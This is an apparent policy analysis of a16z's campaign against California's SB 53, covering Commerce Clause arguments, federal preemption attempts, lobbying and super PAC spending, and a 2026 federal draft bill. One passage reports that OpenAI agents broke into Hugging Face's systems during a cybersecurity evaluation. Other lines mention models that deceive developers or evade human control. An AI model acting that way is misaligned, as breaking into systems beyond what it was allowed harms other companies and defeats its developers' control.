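Most startups build products on existing models, so they have more to fear from 50 different laws on how companies *use* AI than from laws on how developers build models. a16z's *Who Regulates AI* says states should regulate harmful uses within their borders while Congress governs the national market. That division would reduce the number of rules for model developers, but many of the companies a16z calls Little Tech would still face a patchwork of state laws on AI use.

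### The Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not interfere too much with that trade, even when Congress has passed no law. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause, and a16z had already invoked it against SB 1047 in 2024.

The doctrine has three main parts. States may not discriminate against businesses from other states. They may not impose burdens on interstate trade that are "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, a test known as Pike balancing after a 1970 case. And they may not regulate conduct wholly outside their borders, though courts disagree about how much of this rule survives. Few AI laws discriminate, so a16z relies on the other two parts.

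The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though most of its effects fell on farmers in other states. Producers could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there. The justices disagreed on the reasoning, and six of them wanted to keep Pike balancing in some form.

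Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers have fewer choices than pork producers. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot keep them out of California. Companies that offer free products have no price to raise, and small companies may lose customers if they raise prices elsewhere. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation similarly argues that *Ross* does not permit the kinds of AI regulation pending in many states.

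These differences matter less for SB 53 than for a law that requires changes to the model itself. A developer can publish the same report for the whole country without training a separate model for California. In a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, Perault asked three appellate lawyers about SB 53, RAISE and the Colorado law. One, William Jay, said that having to file disclosures before release "may not seem like a very large burden". He was concerned that a company might need one state's permission to release a model anywhere. SB 53 does not require permission, and it lets companies publish their reports at the same time as the model.

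The law's geographic reach is a bigger weakness. Another of the lawyers, Paul Mezzina, contrasted California's ban on *selling* certain pork with a hypothetical ban on *raising* pigs inhumanely in any state if the meat later reached California. He thought the hypothetical ban would still raise serious constitutional questions after *Ross*. SB 53 resembles that ban in one way, since it regulates developers without expressly requiring that they or their releases have any connection to California.

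A developer with no real ties to California might therefore have a reasonable case. But the third lawyer, Allon Kedem, noted that courts may read a broadly worded state law as applying only within the state to avoid this problem. The argument would also be difficult for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to make, since they are based in California.

Under Pike balancing, a challenger would need evidence that SB 53's burdens clearly exceed its benefits. Mezzina gave the example of Iowa's ban on 65-foot truck trailers, which were standard in neighbouring states. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it seriously disrupted traffic and its claimed safety benefits were not credible. a16z's published arguments contain no comparable evidence about SB 53.

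The firm's own lawyers have since acknowledged that such evidence is hard to find. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) write that judges "almost never have the data" to do this balancing well. They propose that states estimate the costs and benefits of each AI law before passing it and review the results every six to twelve months. Both proposals are sensible, but the lack of data also undermines the suggestion in their 2025 essay that the costs of state AI laws may substantially outweigh the benefits.

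An essay in the Harvard Law Review criticises the broader assumption that state AI laws are suspect just because they differ. It compares this with arguments from the early internet, when it seemed impossible to divide online services by location. Mezzina described how courts grew more accepting of state rules as websites became able to identify visitors' locations. That technology can help a chatbot provider follow different state rules, but it doesn't help with model weights that anyone can download.

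Even some opponents of state regulation see limits to the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* says *Ross* narrowed it and proposes a different constitutional argument. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025), which favours limits on state power, accepts that the constitutional basis for barring states from regulating each other's affairs is unsettled. SB 53 will probably survive *Pike* balancing, but its application to out-of-state developers is less certain.

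A court may soon consider some of these questions in another case. In April 2026, xAI challenged Colorado's AI law partly under the dormant Commerce Clause, according to Ramaswamy and Perault. That law concerns algorithmic discrimination, so a ruling on it would not necessarily settle whether SB 53 is constitutional.

### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but the first official reports on it are not due until 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must then start publishing anonymised information about safety incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, and must consider, among other things, whether companies can tell before training a model that the law will apply to them. None of these reports has to measure compliance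 costs, so they may do little to test a16z's claims about startups.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, which exposed gaps in the law. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that on 22 August, OpenAI asked the state to require companies to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity rules. A year earlier, it had warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety.

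SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report a model breaking into another company's systems. Most of the act's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining one covers models that deceive their developers, and it applies only under narrow conditions.

The incident also weakens the argument that laws should govern only the use of AI. The danger arose while OpenAI was testing its own systems, before any customer could misuse them, so consumer protection law would be poorly suited to preventing it.

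OpenAI's request fits a16z's warning that large companies may welcome rules their smaller rivals would struggle to follow. That objection would be much stronger if every frontier developer had to do the extra monitoring than if the duty applied only above the $500 million revenue line, which would exempt startups like Company B. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

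## The push for federal preemption, 2025 to 2026

a16z wanted Congress to take charge of AI models well before SB 53 contained any rules about them. In a February 2025 interview, Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), Perault argued that state-by-state rules burden startups and that regulators should stay far away from model development. What the firm wanted is called federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can do this by writing its own rules in place of the states' rules. It can also just forbid the states to regulate, and the first serious attempt took that form.

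### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to their budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have enforced laws that apply to everyone, for example by prosecuting a fraudster who used AI. The bill set no federal safety rules for the same period.

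Senate Republicans then made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. A late compromise to shorten it to five years failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

a16z was part of the push for the freeze, along with OpenAI and other companies, according to American Bazaar. McCune still defended it the following spring in a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a published conversation with Perault. He said it "ultimately was the right thing to do", that people had completely misunderstood it and that it had almost passed. The vote makes that last claim look odd, but 99 to 1 does understate the moratorium's support. Even Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had failed.

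McCune also denied that the moratorium would have outlawed all state AI regulation. He was right about fraud and other general laws, which states could still have enforced. But California could not have enforced the transparency rules that Wiener added to SB 53 later that month, because a requirement that AI developers publish safety plans is not a general law.

Perault conceded that the moratorium, which a16z backed, went further than the firm's own position. For example, it would have blocked state fraud laws aimed specifically at AI, which a16z would let states pass.

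### What the federal lobbying reports show

a16z reports its federal lobbying under the name A16Z Capital Management, formerly AH Capital Management. American Bazaar gives its spending up to part of the way through 2025, and the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, gives the first quarter of 2026.

| Period | Reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $950,000 |
| 2024 | $1.8 million |
| 2025, part of the year | $1.49 million |
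| January to March 2026 | $660,000 |

In the first quarter of 2026 the firm also paid $120,000 to an outside lobbying company, Miller Strategies. These are large sums for a venture capital firm. By the time a16z had spent $1.49 million on lobbying in 2025, Sequoia Capital had spent $120,000 and the industry's trade group, the National Venture Capital Association, had spent $1.4 million.

None of these figures measures lobbying for AI preemption, because federal reports, like California's, do not divide the money by issue, and a16z also lobbies on cryptocurrency and defence. Some of its outside lobbyists may not work on AI. Raab Government Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2026), effective June, names a16z as the client and lists only a bill on digital assets.

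In *Feeling the Elephant*, cainhillier analyzed lobbying disclosures and found that nearly all mentions of federal preemption before mid-2025 in that session of Congress concerned financial institutions. Because a16z invests in cryptocurrency, a mention of preemption in its filings could refer to financial regulation rather than AI. The same analysis found that the firm lobbied consistently on AI-related issues such as export controls, copyright and safety. Its public statements are better evidence than its filings that it sought preemption, and the amount it spent on that goal is unknown.

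### Leading the Future

In August 2025, a month before SB 53 passed, a political network called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in initial funding. It is built around a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Fortune (2025) named a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as its backers and reported that the network would support friendly candidates of both parties in state and national races. The network's central demand is a single national rulebook for AI that overrides state laws.

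By November 2026, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given the super PAC $25 million, according to Fortune's review of the filings (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Their combined total includes $25 million disclosed in April, which left the super PAC with over $51 million on hand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). News reports often describe a16z itself as the funder. The other main donors are Brockman and his wife, Anna.

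The total raised is less certain. The network announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, put the amount raised by the network's four committees this election cycle at $75.1 million. Part of the gap may be pledges, or money held by an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors.

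The network's largest campaign was against Alex Bores, the co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. It spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, while groups favouring AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting him. Bores lost, but Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that the winner, Micah Lasher, promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Lasher had already been the favourite and had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

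Elsewhere, the network's record in the primaries looked strong. An article republished by Rep. Lieu's office reported that, of the 28 candidates the network had backed, 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Much of that success came from choosing likely winners. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, says AI and cryptocurrency super PACs do this deliberately to raise their win rates and to buy or reward loyalty.

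Leading the Future's network did worse in November's competitive races. Two super PACs linked to the group spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, according to Stan (White puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million). She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. In North Carolina, Laurie Buckhout lost to the Democratic incumbent after the network had spent $509,000 supporting her in the primary. Most of the roughly $10 million the network spent on the general election went to safe seats, and it had just over $20 million left at the end.

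Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians, so winning seats may not have been its main purpose. He said Leading the Future's message is that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Any deterrent effect is hard to measure because election results don't show which legislators quietly dropped a bill, but Lasher, at least, was not deterred.

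### A second failure in Congress and an executive order

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, giving supporters of preemption a new state law to point to. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by 19 November, Republicans in Congress were again circulating language to block the enforcement of state AI laws. House leaders considered attaching the language to the annual defence bill. President Trump also backed preemption that month, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

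Opposition came from both parties. A Republican state representative from South Carolina wrote a letter opposing the idea, which nearly 300 state lawmakers signed, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, defended his state's right to legislate, according to The Daily Upside. Congress left the language out of the defence bill. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, attributes the failure of both attempts in Congress that year to bipartisan resistance.

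Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", in words quoted by WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation. It did four main things:

- It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
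- It told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous.
- It threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.
- It asked White House advisers to draft a proposal for Congress.

Andreessen Horowitz had been making the constitutional argument since 2024. But an executive order instructs federal agencies and does not itself cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal preemption move since the order on similar grounds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

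No federal lawsuit over SB 53 appears to have been filed by early December 2026. The act was still in force in summer 2026, when OpenAI asked California to strengthen it.

### What a16z would put in a federal law

After the moratorium failed, a16z published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which set out what the firm wanted Congress to enact. Several of its nine parts cover spending on research, worker training and computing for startups. The parts on the states, transparency and catastrophic risk are the ones relevant to SB 53.

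Congress would take the lead in regulating model development. States would keep their criminal and civil laws against harmful uses of AI, including laws on consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety and mental health. They could lead in areas they traditionally govern, such as insurance and education, and their courts would still hear injury claims.

Developers of base models (the general models on which others build products) would have to publish a short list of "AI model facts":

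- who built the model;
- when it came out and what period its training data covers;
- its intended uses and its types of input and output;
- the languages it supports;
- its terms of service or licence.

Less powerful models would be exempt, though the roadmap sets no threshold. The firm argues that longer disclosures would burden startups and might violate constitutional limits on compelled speech. It also proposes duties for companies that offer AI to the public, such as parental controls for teenagers' accounts and procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

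The list closely resembles the basic report that SB 53 already requires from every frontier developer. In effect, a16z accepts the least demanding part of California's law as a national rule but leaves out the rest, including the safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

The roadmap assigns the work on catastrophic risk to the government. It suggests, as one option, a federal technical office that would test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to evade human control. Developers would have no duty to submit their models or act on the results. The firm also argues that AI creates no net new cyber risk because it helps defenders as well as attackers. That doesn't follow, since attackers could gain more than defenders or gain it sooner.

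### The firm's access to the White House

a16z had an unusually good chance of getting its ideas heard. Senior Republican congressional aides, like the White House officials who call McCune, regularly turned to the firm first on AI, Bloomberg Law reported in February 2026. The account rests on current and former aides in both places. Andreessen and Horowitz had backed Trump in 2024, and people from the firm had joined his administration. Scott Kupor, a managing partner at a16z for over 16 years, runs the federal personnel office, and McCune referred to Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, as "our former colleague".

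By spring 2026 the White House had sent Congress an outline for AI legislation. According to Perault, it proposed preempting state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", with a focus on rules about AI development, while leaving states their traditional police powers and control over zoning. a16z had proposed a similar division of authority. The firm may have influenced the outline, but the resemblance is weak evidence of that, because an administration hostile to regulation could have reached the same position on its own. Neither Bloomberg's account nor McCune's identifies a passage that a16z wrote.

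McCune said Democrats had asked for more detail and for "something like an SB 53 safety framework" in any federal bill. He repeated the firm's objections to such frameworks, and Perault said a16z would "strongly oppose" them. McCune had been less critical on the day Newsom signed SB 53, when he praised its provisions for startups. A federal version could copy SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold to exempt startups.

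The two men were more open to testing. Perault suggested that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could offer a range of affordable benchmarks, with companies publishing their results. He opposed any required score, which he regards as a licence to release a model. He also objected to voluntary certification that came with legal protection, since large companies would find certification easier to get.

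### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but would not affect state laws on the use or deployment of AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it would also impose federal duties on the largest developers.

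Many of those duties come directly from SB 53. The draft has the same $500 million revenue threshold, the same requirement to publish frameworks and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. It would add regular audits, which Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes as twice-yearly.

| | SB 53 | a16z's roadmap | June 2026 draft |
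|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Above $500 million revenue | Not required | Above $500 million revenue |
| Audits | Not required | Not required | Twice a year for large developers |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not proposed | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | Not specified | $1 million per day |

Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. But the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. Similar but somewhat stricter federal rules would probably replace SB 53's main rules for developers. California would also be unable to update its own rules for three years, so it could not grant OpenAI's August request for compulsory monitoring during training.

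It is unclear whether a16z supports the draft. The draft offers the preemption of development rules that the firm had sought, but only temporarily. It also contains the safety frameworks that Perault had said the firm would oppose. He had singled out audits as paperwork that burdens startups for little benefit. The draft's revenue threshold, though, weakens the firm's usual argument about Little Tech.

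The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times.

### Would preemption leave a gap?

Opponents of preemption fear that Congress will remove state rules and put little or nothing in their place. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which opposes freezing state progress "without adequate federal safeguards". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that states have been a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some opponents also argue that letting states experiment is worth more than uniform rules when a technology changes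 this fast.

The fear was well founded in 2025, when the moratorium included no federal safety rules. It is much less justified for the June 2026 draft, which would regulate the largest developers more strictly than California does. Carson objected to that draft for a different reason, that it turns the existing floor for state laws into a ceiling.

a16z replies that preemption would never leave AI lawless, because states could still punish fraud, discrimination and other harmful uses. McCune compares this to banking and energy, where federal and state rules exist side by side, and says nobody would want California to govern finance for the whole country. Perault adds that Democrats who like California setting a national standard would feel differently if Texas or Florida did it.

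Perault's point is fair, and it applies to any state law with national reach. The comparison with finance supports a16z's position less, because the federal agencies McCune named, which oversee securities, derivatives and banks, impose detailed rules before anything goes wrong. National banks also need a federal charter to open, which is the kind of permission a16z most wants to keep out of AI. Its roadmap would give Congress the leading role without giving developers duties comparable to those of financial firms.

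The reply, like the firm's case against SB 53, leaves out dangers that arise while a company is building or testing a model. The roadmap would preempt state rules on those dangers and offer a testing office and a short fact sheet instead. The opponents are largely right about how a16z's proposal handles these dangers.

McCune also argued that without a national standard, the United States would lose the AI race to China. He gave no evidence that laws like SB 53 had slowed American developers.

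### After the midterms

In spring 2026, McCune said a federal law could pass by the end of the year or take another two years. Congress had not passed one by early December, and the elections had given Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this change could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

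Trump can still veto a bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the possibility of a veto should push Congress towards light regulation, since many of its members want heavy rules and the administration does not.

The coalition behind preemption has also become less united. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, that OpenAI now seeks state laws as a route to national rules, which its strategist Chris Lehane calls "reverse federalism", while its president still funds Leading the Future.

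a16z's own position has moved less. It went from backing a bare moratorium to proposing a full federal law, and McCune now describes the moratorium as only a "temporary reprieve". But the firm's basic demand is the one Perault made in February 2025, that states should leave model development alone. Democrats are unlikely to grant that without something like SB 53's safety frameworks in return, which is the part of the bargain a16z had said it would oppose.
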